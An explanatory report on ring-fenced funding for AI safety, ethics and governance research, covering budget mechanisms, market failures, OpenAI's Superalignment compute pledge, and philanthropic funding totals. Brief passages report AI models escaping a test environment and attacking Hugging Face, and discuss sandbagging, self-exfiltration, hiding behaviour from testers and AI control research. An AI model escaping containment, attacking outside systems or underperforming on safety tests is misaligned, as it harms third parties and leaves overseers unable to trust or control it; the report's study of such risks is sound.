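# Ring-fenced funding for AI safety, ethics and governance research

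## What is ring-fenced research funding, and which research would it protect?

Ring-fenced funding is money that its holder may spend only on a stated purpose. British governments have ring-fenced council grants, and politicians have proposed ring-fencing money for the health service. Researchers and campaigners now want the same protection for research on the safety, ethics and governance of artificial intelligence (AI), because they fear that spending on more capable AI systems will outpace spending on this work. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) cited estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety, and asked large technology companies and public funders to give at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use.

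In its budget memorandum to Parliament, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) defined a ring-fenced budget as one whose savings may not be used to relieve pressures on other budgets without the British Treasury's express permission. If a satellite programme runs over budget, for example, the department cannot cover the gap from a ring-fenced safety fund without that permission, even when the fund has money to spare.

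A ring-fence stops money from being diverted to other uses, but it does not guarantee that the money will be spent. Under HM Treasury's *Consolidated budgeting guidance* (2025) for the 2025–26 financial year, departments could carry only a limited part of an underspend into the next year, and only if they forecast it in time. A ring-fenced fund that cannot find enough good projects before the year ends may therefore lose part of its budget.

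### The forms of ring-fence

The simplest form is a fixed sum. In its research plans to 2029/30, DSIT (2025) allotted £60 million a year for four years to the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, the Australian member of parliament Kate Chaney (2026) argued for raising funding for her country's institute, and suggested that A$100 million a year would be minor beside a federal budget of A$735 billion. Recipients can plan around a fixed sum, but inflation erodes its value, and it does not grow with AI spending elsewhere.

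A floor share is a minimum percentage of a budget that must go to the protected purpose. The minimum sum rises and falls with the budget, and the funder remains free to give more. BBC News' *Why the Treasury is no fan of a ring-fenced 'NHS tax'* reports that Treasury officials disliked the idea of a dedicated health tax partly because tax revenue can fall, and health spending would have fallen with it.

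A set-aside is a ring-fence inside a larger programme, usually a percentage of that programme's budget. The US Human Genome Project used one to pay for research on the ethical, legal and social implications of genetics. The protected research shares a budget with the science it examines, so it grows with the programme and loses its funding when the programme ends.

In a themed call for proposals, a funder invites applications on a stated topic and sets aside money for the winners. The UK government opened one such call, the £5 million Challenge Fund, through AISI in March 2025 for research on threats such as the misuse of AI. AISI's larger Alignment Project has over £27 million, including £5.6 million from the AI company OpenAI, for about 60 projects, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. A call protects funding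 for its topic for one round. That protection also depends on demand from applicants, because under its plans to 2029/30 DSIT can reallocate money from programmes that underspend, such as calls with low take-up.

A standing institute has its own staff, remit and budget, and chooses projects within that remit from year to year. In DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers promised to keep the institute's annual funding at the 2024–25 level of its predecessor, a government taskforce, for the rest of the decade, provided the institute showed a continuing need for that much public money.

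One of these forms can contain another. The AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, is a standing institute funded with a fixed sum, and it runs its own themed funding calls. It says its grant funding is more than £15 million.

### Who can undo it

The legal basis for any of these forms can be strong or weak, and statute is the strongest. If a law requires an agency to spend 5% of a budget on safety research, officials who spend less break the law, and only the legislature can change the figure. According to the DSIT memorandum, Britain's Parliament votes each year on broad totals for the department, such as its limits on day-to-day and capital spending. These votes therefore do not legally require the department to spend a set amount on AI safety.

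Protection below those totals comes from the Spending Review, the multi-year settlement between the Treasury and each department. A settlement can include what HM Treasury calls a policy ring-fence, and departments may not move money across it except as the settlement specifies. But the Treasury can relax this restriction, and its ministers can change the budgeting guidance at any time, so a settlement restricts the department much more than it restricts the government.

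The Treasury used this power during a round of deficit reduction, when it lifted ring-fences on £1.7 billion of council funding so that councils could decide where to absorb cuts of £1.165 billion, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Treasury relaxes ring-fencing to enable councils to choose where to make cuts*. Ministers had long accepted that ring-fencing can be an important tool for bringing about change, but there was also a respectable argument for relaxing it. Nick Raynsford, answering for the government in Hansard (2003), warned that too many ring-fenced grants erode local discretion and divert resources into bureaucracy. The episode suggests that a ring-fence that rests on a settlement is weakest when budgets shrink, which is when its beneficiaries most need it.

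On the published figures, AISI has a named allocation that DSIT could revise. Civil Service World's Spending Review coverage traced the institute's £240 million to DSIT's settlement and described AISI as a directorate of the department, which means it is not a separate legal body. The ring-fenced items listed in the 2026 DSIT memorandum are depreciation and financial transactions such as loans and equity stakes, and AISI is not among them. The institute's £60 million appears in a different table, which the department provided as context and expressly did not treat as a firm spending commitment. The settlement may still contain a policy ring-fence that the list omits.

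An agency decision is weaker still, since the agency that opens a themed call can choose not to repeat it. A company pledge is the weakest protection. Unless the company has signed a grant agreement or contract, its executives can withdraw the money, and no outside body can make them pay.

### Safety, ethics and governance research

A ring-fence also needs a definition of the research it covers. AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through failure, misuse or loss of human control. Alignment research is the part of safety research that tries to make systems act as their developers and users intend. AI ethics research examines moral and social effects such as discrimination, loss of privacy and poor labour conditions. AI governance research deals with the laws, institutions and technical tools people use to oversee AI. Capability research, by contrast, aims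 to make AI systems able to do more.

DSIT's 2023 plan for the institute included a project of each kind. The safety project was to test whether an AI system can deceive its operators or replicate itself autonomously. The ethics project was to develop techniques for finding bias in training data, but DSIT listed it under products for AI governance. The governance project was to develop methods for verifying that a system complies with national regulations. DSIT could give all three to a safety institute because it defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, including psychological, social and economic harms. Most ethics research would qualify for a fund that used this definition, but much of it would not qualify for a fund restricted to serious harm from failure, misuse or loss of control.

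Bengio and colleagues also took a broad view. Their list of research problems includes the inner workings of opaque models, methods for reducing bias, and the tests for dangerous capabilities that regulators would rely on.

There is good evidence that the subjects overlap. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, many of them from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Both groups worked on interpretability (explaining why a system produces a given output), the reliability of benchmarks, governance, and building human values into AI systems. On interpretability, ethics researchers asked whether people could understand and act on an explanation of an automated decision, whereas safety researchers more often traced the mechanisms inside a model to monitor or control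 it. Governance research partly overlaps with both fields. The ethics papers on governance concentrated on liability and accountability, and the safety papers on technical reliability and misuse.

The researchers mix much less than their subjects do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged, meaning that they neither discussed the other field's positions in any depth nor combined its concerns with their own. They used a language model to score the papers and checked 272 by hand. Their scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's, but agreement became substantial after they read the model's explanations and revised some of their own scores. The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, but the majority is very large.

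Roytburg and Miller (2025) found a similar divide in different data. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, they sorted 6,442 conference papers by keyword and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. But 51% of authors with at least two papers had published work with keywords from both fields.

A single fund for "safety and ethics" would therefore serve two groups that seldom work together and that compete for money. Roytburg and Miller describe an argument made by some ethics researchers that attention to extreme future risks draws talent and funding away from people whom AI already harms. If most of a joint fund's reviewers came from one group, the other might get little. Separate funds would prevent that, but shared subjects such as interpretability might not clearly belong to either.

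The border between safety and capability research is also unclear. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found some methods only in the safety papers, including self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data. Developers also use this method to train their most capable language models. A laboratory could describe such work in the terms a safety fund requires without changing what it does, a practice known as relabelling.

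### Crowding out and additionality

The amount a funder protects does not show how much research it adds, because the new money may cause other spending or other research to fall. This effect is called crowding out. Suppose a government protects 50 units for safety research, and a charity responds by withdrawing 20 that it would otherwise have given. Total funding rises by only 30. If 10 of the government's units then pay for relabelled work that a laboratory would have done anyway, the fund's additionality, meaning the research that happens only because of the fund, is worth about 20.

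Public funding can also have the opposite effect, crowding in, by attracting private money. DSIT estimates that each pound of public research money brings in £2 of private research money on average, though this figure covers public research in general and may not hold for AI safety. OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project is hard to classify because it counts as crowding in only if OpenAI would not otherwise have spent the same amount on alignment. In its 2023 plan, DSIT tried to fund work that would not otherwise happen by directing the institute towards research that academia and industry could not or did not take up.

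### Four senses of stagnation

A field can stagnate by at least four measures. Its funding can stop rising, as AISI's planned allocation does at £60 million. Its share of AI research can fall. The number of people in it can level off, although that number depends heavily on who is counted. Roytburg and Miller found 20,690 authors across safety and ethics, but only 4,564 had written more than one paper in their collection. The field can also produce few new results even as money and staff increase, because the problems are hard or the researchers are working on the wrong ones.

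It is easy to confuse the amount of money in a safety fund with its size relative to capability spending. Ignoring crowding out, the table compares three versions of the earlier hypothetical fund of 50 with a capability budget of 1,000 that grows by 50% a year. The brackets show each sum as a percentage of the capability budget.

| Year | Capability budget | Fixed sum | Sum growing 20% a year | 5% floor share |
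|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 50 (5.0%) | 50 (5.0%) | 50 (5.0%) |
| 1 | 1,500 | 50 (3.3%) | 60 (4.0%) | 75 (5.0%) |
| 2 | 2,250 | 50 (2.2%) | 72 (3.2%) | 113 (5.0%) |
| 3 | 3,375 | 50 (1.5%) | 86 (2.6%) | 169 (5.0%) |
| 4 | 5,063 | 50 (1.0%) | 104 (2.0%) | 253 (5.0%) |

In the middle version, safety funding doubles over four years but falls relative to capability funding. Safety research is thriving by most ordinary standards, yet capability researchers began with 20 units for every unit of safety money and now have 49.

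In general, if safety money grows at a yearly rate *g* and capability money at a rate *c*, an initial share *s* becomes *s* × ((1 + *g*)/(1 + *c*))^*t* after *t* years. The share holds steady only if the two rates match. If safety money grows by 20% a year and capability money by 50%, the share loses a fifth of its value every year. Growth of 50% is not a high assumption, since Bengio and colleagues reported in 2024 that investment in training the most advanced models was tripling annually. At that pace, the fixed sum's share would fall from 5% to about 0.06% in four years.

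The floor share avoids this decline, but it exposes safety funding to cuts in the capability budget. If the capability budget halved to 500, a 5% floor would guarantee only 25, while the fixed sum would still provide 50. A falling share matters more if the need for safety research grows with capability spending. If each new generation of systems brings new ways to fail, 104 units in year four may achieve less than 50 did at the start, though the doubling is a real gain if the main problems stay the same.

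## Why might companies, donors and open grant competitions underfund this research?

Ring-fenced funding is worthwhile only if existing funders would otherwise spend too little on safety, ethics and governance research. Companies, philanthropic donors and general research councils all fund some of this work, but each has different reasons to neglect parts of it. The evidence is stronger for some of these reasons than for others.

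### Public goods, outsiders and competition

Published safety research is what economists call a public good, because one person's use of it leaves no less for others and its producer cannot easily keep others from using it. If a laboratory finds a way to detect when a model is deceiving its operators and publishes the method, every rival can use it for free. Suppose the research costs 10 units and the method is worth 4 to each of five companies. Together they would gain 20, so the work is worth doing. But no company would spend 10 to gain 4, and each would rather wait for another to pay.

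A company could instead keep the method secret and use it to sell a safer product than its rivals. That gives it more reason to do the research, but the other four companies must then repeat the work or go without. Companies sometimes promise to share. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and counted the safety of other companies' models as part of its job.

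The incentive is weaker still when the harm falls on outsiders. If a model gives its users wrong answers, they leave and the developer loses money. If a criminal uses the same model to break into a hospital's computers, most of the loss falls on the hospital and its patients, who may never have bought anything from the developer. Economists call such a loss an externality. Courts can shift some of it to the developer by awarding damages, but a company cannot pay more than it owns, so lawsuits are a poor deterrent to a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

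Competition also penalises cautious developers. Suppose two developers, Firm A and Firm B, can each release a model now or spend six months on safety research first. The table gives their hypothetical profits, with Firm A's first in each pair.

| | Firm B delays | Firm B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A delays | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| Firm A releases now | 10, 2 | 5, 5 |

Firm A earns more by releasing now whether Firm B waits (10 instead of 8) or releases (5 instead of 2). Firm B is in the same position, so both release and earn 5 each, although they would have earned 8 each if both had waited. Ring-fenced funding can pay outside researchers to develop safety methods, but each firm would still earn more by releasing now than by taking the time to use them. Only an agreement or a law that binds both firms would change that.

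Leading companies do sometimes slow down. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused AI training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). In July its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the pause covered some of OpenAI's frontier training and that its rival Anthropic saw no need for one. The table is therefore too simple, because a firm that has just had a serious accident may lose more by carrying on than by stopping. But OpenAI paused after the damage, and the argument for protected funding is mostly about research that should happen beforehand.

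### What companies have good reason to fund

The best reply to the argument so far is that companies already profit from reliable products. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue in *AI Governance through Markets* that businesses treat AI risk as business risk, and that uncertainty about it keeps many of them from adopting AI at all. A developer that reduces the uncertainty can win those customers. Insurers can charge safer companies less, auditors can certify them, large buyers can write safety standards into their contracts, and investors can check for hidden liabilities before investing. Such pressure has worked in commercial property, where some owners in high-risk areas put on new roofs to get better rates after insurers raised premiums.

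Tomei and colleagues write the value of an AI investment to a company as

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

where RAV stands for risk-adjusted value. E(X) is the expected profit, σ(X) is its standard deviation (a measure of how widely the possible profits vary), and λ is the strength of the company's dislike of that variation. Take a product with an expected profit of 100 and a standard deviation of 40, and a company whose λ is 0.5. The product is worth 100 − 0.5 × 40 = 80 to the company. If reliability research costs 5 and halves the variation, the value rises to 95 − 0.5 × 20 = 85, and the company should pay for it.

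Now suppose another project also costs 5, spares outsiders 50 units of expected harm and has no other effect on the company's profits. The value to the company falls to 95 − 0.5 × 40 = 75, so it has no financial reason to go ahead, although society would gain 45. E(X) includes only the company's private returns unless someone adds the external harm to it. Tomei and colleagues regard the failure to price such harm as a market failure, and they do not claim that markets alone can protect the public.

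Even companies' own incentive to fund this research can be unreliable. During hype, companies may underestimate their risks, and investors may accept more risk. Insurers find opaque models hard to assess, and if many businesses build on the same model, one fault could lead all of them to claim at once.

On this reasoning, companies should willingly fund research on wrong answers, leaks of customer data and the theft of their models. They have less reason to study harm to people who are not their customers, such as job applicants rejected by screening software that an employer bought. Companies also have little commercial reason to study systems that may not exist for years.

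Some research could cost a developer money if it succeeded. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) discusses sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in safety tests than it could, and notes that developers can have an incentive to meet regulatory standards by understating what a model can do. A good test for hidden abilities might therefore delay a product launch. Even so, Anthropic has published work on sandbagging. Governance research raises a similar difficulty, because a method for checking whether a developer has obeyed the law is useful mainly to the inspector.

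### OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute

OpenAI once promised to support the kind of research that companies have least commercial reason to fund. On 5 July 2023 it said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, would lead the new Superalignment team. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years by building an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and using large amounts of compute to scale up its work.

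The pledge applied to the compute OpenAI had secured "to date" in July 2023, so it promised a fixed amount, not a minimum share of future compute. OpenAI dedicated that compute to the alignment problem rather than to the Superalignment team, which it described as its main bet on basic research. It expected many other teams to contribute, so it could have counted their work toward the pledge too.

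OpenAI also did not say how it would spread the compute over the four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quoted a person familiar with the team who said its members never learned whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years with most of the compute in the fourth.

About six people told Kahn that the team never received close to 20%. It got a much smaller share of the company's regular compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and they routinely refused its requests for more between reviews. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it later told Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, for an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation (quoted at length in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI #16*), that the real figure was 1–2% of the company's compute. One researcher added that most of this compute came from the oldest cluster, which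 had the worst chips. Team members believed that OpenAI was keeping better hardware for profitable work, which the company disputed.

The two percentages may be shares of different totals. OpenAI pledged a share of the compute it had secured by July 2023, whereas the 1–2% seems to be a share of what it had while the team was at work. If the company's compute had tripled in between, 2% of the later total would equal 6% of the original. That would be enough for the first year if the pledge meant 5% a year, but far too little if it meant 20%.

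Most of this evidence comes from anonymous sources, some of whom may have had grievances against the company, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. But Leike publicly gave a similar account when he resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to the *New Yorker*, he had complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, who told him that the commitment had never been realistic. The team therefore very likely received much less compute than a reasonable reader of the pledge would have expected.

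The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, and did not return to work after the company reinstated Altman. Kahn's sources said Sutskever had been the only member with enough influence to get compute for the team, although one thought the shortages had begun before the dispute. After Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 and moved its remaining members elsewhere in the company. The team had published some research, including experiments in using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the lack of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

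Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike that they wanted rigorous testing and a close link between safety and capabilities. Kahn took this to mean much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. That may be a good research strategy, but it is also what we would expect if commercial incentives shaped the research, because tests on a current model help the company sell it.

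The pledge was useful to OpenAI whether or not the company delivered the compute. Leike told the *New Yorker* that the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool". A company gets that benefit when it makes the promise but bears most of the cost later, when the chips could be earning money elsewhere. The Superalignment team had no protection against this because its compute came out of the same quarterly budget as everyone else's.

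This is one pledge by one company, and OpenAI said at the time that the new work would add to its existing research on the safety of current models. The company is also willing to devote substantial resources to safety when its own operations are at risk. According to Constantin, it said in August 2026 that its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to its compute use. Monitoring can prevent another attack that OpenAI would have to answer for, whereas much of the benefit of the Superalignment research would have come years later and gone partly to rivals.

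OpenAI has continued to reorganise its safety staff. In February 2026 it disbanded its Mission Alignment team and gave the members other roles (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). The *Financial Times* then reported that at the end of July the company had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Researchers who move to other teams may continue the same work, so a reorganisation need not mean a cut. But once the work no longer has its own team, outsiders find it harder to track its funding.

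### Company money in universities

Companies also fund academics, and critics worry about which questions get funded as well as how much money there is. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared large technology companies with the tobacco industry, which spent heavily on university research after scientists linked smoking to lung cancer. They examined the published records of computer science faculty at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto to see whether any of 14 technology companies had ever given each professor a grant or award. They then widened the check to cover company funding for graduate study and any past employment, including internships and consultancy.

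The table leaves out professors whose records had too little information to classify them. The ethics group consists of professors who published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020.

| Faculty group | Direct company funding | Any financial tie |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
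| AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

Direct funding was no more common among the ethics group than among AI researchers in general, so the figures give no sign that companies singled out ethicists. Still, it seems to have been hard to find an AI ethics researcher in these departments with no financial history in the industry. The share of the ethics group that had received direct funding could be anywhere from 39% to 71%, because 16 of the 49 people had too little information online to tell. The measure also counts one small award from years ago the same as a laboratory's dependence on company money.

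Abdalla and Abdalla think company funding influences research mainly through the choice of questions, because academics who need grants will propose what a company is likely to support. A financial tie does not prove bias, and the tobacco industry's research council paid for a good deal of sound science. But its lawyers rejected proposals that acknowledged that nicotine is addictive or that smoking is dangerous, and most of its money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco.

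Documents from litigation revealed those motives. Nobody has comparable documents for the technology industry, and Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove any intention to influence universities. The closest evidence they cite is leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone". This is good evidence that Google pressured its own staff, but weak evidence about outside academics with Google grants.

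Academics who read early versions of the paper objected that peer review would catch biased work. Abdalla and Abdalla answered that medicine also had peer review, and that health researchers had not accepted it as a solution to tobacco industry funding. Reviewers can only judge the studies they receive, so they cannot correct for a study that nobody proposed because no company would have paid for it.

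Other objections are harder to answer, and Abdalla and Abdalla concede several of them. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, which few would say of cigarette makers. Damage from a recommendation algorithm is also much harder to establish than a death from lung cancer. Abdalla and Abdalla chose tobacco partly for the hostile reaction it provokes, so the comparison may persuade readers of more than the evidence supports. The four universities they studied are elite institutions that attract unusual amounts of funding. And some critical research is nearly impossible without access to systems that companies keep secret, so an academic who cut every tie with those companies might have to give it up.

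Disclosing conflicts of interest is the mildest remedy. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes protocols on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods for outside organisations that examine the company's models and safeguards on site. Abdalla and Abdalla favour separating academics from company money, or at least severely limiting their financial ties. A ring-fenced public fund could offer academics another source of grants, but its independence would be less clear if companies paid into it, as OpenAI does with Britain's Alignment Project.

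### Open grant competitions

General research councils may underfund work that spans several fields because they usually send proposals to specialists in established disciplines and fund the ones ranked highest. For example, a project on how inspectors could verify an international agreement on AI data centres needs computer security, law and international relations. The security specialist may reasonably find the engineering routine and the lawyer may reasonably find the legal analysis thin, but nobody judges the value of combining the fields. If both reviewers give the project 3.5 out of 5 and the council funds only proposals that average above 4, it loses to a narrower project that specialists in a single field admire.

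Suitable reviewers may be especially scarce for AI safety and ethics, since Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that researchers in one field seldom engage with the other. A council can reduce the problem by appointing mixed panels. It should also not assume that every rejection shows bias, because a project that needs three disciplines can be weak in more ways than a project that needs one.

O'Brien and colleagues warn that funders without good guidance may also favour the most visible laboratories and the prevailing approaches over less publicised work that would achieve more. To provide some guidance, they invited 515 researchers to rate 105 technical areas of AI reliability and security, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Roughly half of those who gave their background worked in academia, and most of the others worked in industry or non-profits.

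The respondents rated only areas they knew, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For importance, they rated whether solving an area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of economic damage. For tractability, they rated whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to give each area a "promise" score out of 25.

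Forecasting which new abilities will emerge as models grow came first, with 5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25. Tests for dangerous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities followed at 20.22, and tests for deception and related behaviour at 20.19. Respondents rated other areas as important but doubted that $10 million would achieve much. The summary of the survey counts eight of these, while the results list nine:

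| Research area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling access to models and hardening their interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Securing the supply chain and development process | 4.57 | 3.00 |
| Understanding how language models reason, and their limits | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| Preventing a model from copying itself out of its developer's systems | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| Protecting model weights (the numbers learned in training) and security keys | 4.50 | 3.25 |
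| Confidential computing and isolated environments | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Eliciting knowledge that a model has but does not report | 4.25 | 3.25 |
| Using weaker AI systems to train stronger ones safely | 4.00 | 3.22 |

A low tractability score here does not mean an area is hopeless. O'Brien and colleagues think these areas probably need larger programmes that last several years, which a competition for small two-year grants would not provide. But companies have strong reasons to pay for some of them. A developer that has spent a fortune on training a model will want to protect its weights from theft, with or without a public fund. The case for public money looks stronger for research on eliciting a model's hidden knowledge, because it could reveal things a developer would rather not have to report.

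The rankings are based on very few answers. The survey produced 546 assessments, or about five per area, and 29 areas had too few to rank. Only three people rated the importance of the top area. If one of them had answered 4 instead of 5, the area's promise score would have fallen to 19.83 and it would have come third. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody can check whether respondents favoured their own specialities. O'Brien and colleagues also deliberately left out governance and policy research.

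The survey is also only indirect evidence of underfunding. A researcher who says that another $10 million would help is judging the value of extra money, and specialists in most sciences would probably say the same. Of the 31 respondents who prioritised work on anticipating dangerous abilities, only five volunteered that a lack of money for top talent was the main bottleneck. Still, 52 of the 53 respondents named at least one area where they thought the problem was important and the money would bring progress.

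### Donors

Philanthropic donors do not have to satisfy customers or a panel of specialists, so they can fund a topic before any discipline has accepted it. Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, developed an approach called AI control, which aims to keep people safe from an AI system even if the system tries to escape their control. According to O'Brien and colleagues, its funders included the foundation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. Google DeepMind and staff at the UK AI Security Institute have since endorsed the approach. Donors surely also fund many ideas that come to nothing, but those attract less notice, so one success is weak evidence of how well donors choose on average.

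Donors can also target topics that companies have reason to avoid. In a call for proposals that closed in April 2025, Open Philanthropy planned to spend $40 million across 21 research areas, including whether models can hide dangerous behaviour from their testers.

This system is weak because it depends on a few people. Open Philanthropy appears repeatedly in O'Brien and colleagues' examples. Besides Redwood, it helped to pay for Epoch AI, which forecasts AI capabilities, and for research on tasks at which larger models do worse. If one foundation changes its priorities, several research groups may lose money in the same year.

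The FTX Future Fund showed how quickly such money can arrive and disappear. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and his colleagues launched the fund in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year. AI was among its main interests. The fund made its own grants and also gave budgets to outside experts, who could recommend projects without a long formal review. By the middle of the year it had committed more than $100 million across its causes, a pace few research councils could match.

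In November customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, and the exchange filed for bankruptcy within days. The fund's staff resigned the day before the filing and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. Researchers who had hired people or turned down other work because of those promises had to find new money at short notice. Those who had already been paid risked having to return the money, because the managers of the bankrupt company set out to recover what FTX had given away. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

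Fraud on this scale is rare, but the fund's dependence on one fortune was not unusual. Large donors often hold most of their wealth in a single company or industry, so their fortunes can fall just as their grantees need the next payment, however good the research is. Governments cut research budgets too, but seldom within a week, and they do not normally ask for last year's grants back. A fund that held several years of grant money in cash, beyond the reach of its donor's creditors, would have protected its researchers much better than promises of future payments.

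Donors whose wealth comes from AI may also have a conflict of interest. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, and all but one of its board members also sit on the company's board, according to the *New Yorker* extracts in thezvi's post. If the foundation gave away a steady percentage of its assets, its grants would grow with the company's value, much as a floor share grows with a budget. But research that led to stricter regulation of OpenAI could reduce the value of the shares that pay for the grants, and the shared board members also have duties to the company.

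## How much money and how many people does this research have?

Philanthropic funders gave roughly $500 million to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. Governments probably spent $100–200 million in 2025. AI companies may have spent $400–700 million on their own safety work, although that range is little better than a guess. The field had about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff in 2025, though this count probably misses many people. These estimates leave out most AI ethics research.

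### Philanthropic funders

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and supporting new organisations). It expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. These figures exclude biosecurity grants.

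The total committed in 2026 probably overstates how much research the money will pay for that year, because grantees may spend a commitment over several years. For example, Coefficient Giving's staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. The whole sum would count as a 2026 commitment, but Epoch would spend an average of about $23 million a year.

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, an independent digest, covers eleven funders. Its figures add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. The 2025 total includes $400 million for Coefficient Giving, but the funder's own figure is $351 million, which would lower the total to about $500 million.

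Many of the bulletin's entries are best guesses. For example, the published total for Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises other donors, rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June 2026. The bulletin doubles that $177 million increase to estimate about $350 million for the year. Some money also appears twice, because one funder gives to another that makes its own grants.

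Coefficient Giving accounts for about 70% of the 2025 total and 56% of the 2026 total, so the field still depends heavily on one funder, though less than it did. Few people handle the money. The bulletin lists 70 AI safety staff at Coefficient Giving. It lists two at the OpenAI Foundation, with expected giving of $250 million in 2026. Coefficient Giving says its work is limited mainly by staff time.

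Older figures for the same funder also depend heavily on definitions. Tomei and colleagues cite $46 million from Open Philanthropy for AI safety in 2023. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an independent history of the field's funding and publications, puts the funder's technical safety total for 2024 at about $28 million, a sixth of the $168 million that Coefficient Giving reports for that year. Security and fieldbuilding may explain much of the gap. The apparent 39% fall from $46 million to $28 million in 2024, and the more than twelvefold rise from there to $351 million, may therefore reflect different definitions rather than changes in funding.

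Ethics and public-interest work has much smaller dedicated funds. The European AI & Society Fund distributed €2.4 million in 2025 and received a record 325 proposals, according to its *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026*. It supports organisations working on subjects such as migration and consumer rights, and not all of them do research. Universities also pay for ethics research through ordinary salaries, which a list of specialist funders would leave out.

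### The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge

The OpenAI Foundation has promised far more than any other funder. It pledged $25 billion to two causes, curing diseases and AI resilience, meaning the institutions and safeguards that let society limit harm from AI. Bret Taylor, who chairs the foundation's board, described the plans in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, as did Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the resilience programme, in *Resilience in the age of AI*. Neither says how much each cause will get, and Zaremba says only that the foundation expects to invest the money "in the years ahead".

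Even the resilience money will only partly go to AI safety research. Zaremba lists four initial areas: biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. The model safety work includes independent testing and alignment research. The biological work may include protective equipment and indoor air cleaning, which could limit the damage from misuse of AI but are not research on AI.

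The foundation has so far spent a small fraction of the pledge. Its 2025 grants came to about $41 million, according to a *New York Times* report on its tax filing, reposted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that $40.5 million went to 208 community organisations in December 2025. Almost none of the 2025 money can therefore have paid for safety research, and the bulletin lists the foundation's safety giving for that year as zero.

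The foundation's spending rose quickly in 2026. Taylor expected it to invest at least $1 billion over the following year across all its programmes. By December it had approved $1 billion in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news item on the same filing.

| Stage | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged, with no end date | $25 billion | Curing diseases and AI resilience |
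| Approved in the eight months to December 2026 | $1 billion | All programmes |
| Paid out by December 2026 | Several hundred million dollars | All programmes |
| Resilience grants the foundation was finalising earlier in 2026 | Over $130 million | The four resilience areas |
| Paid out in 2025 | About $41 million | Almost entirely community organisations |

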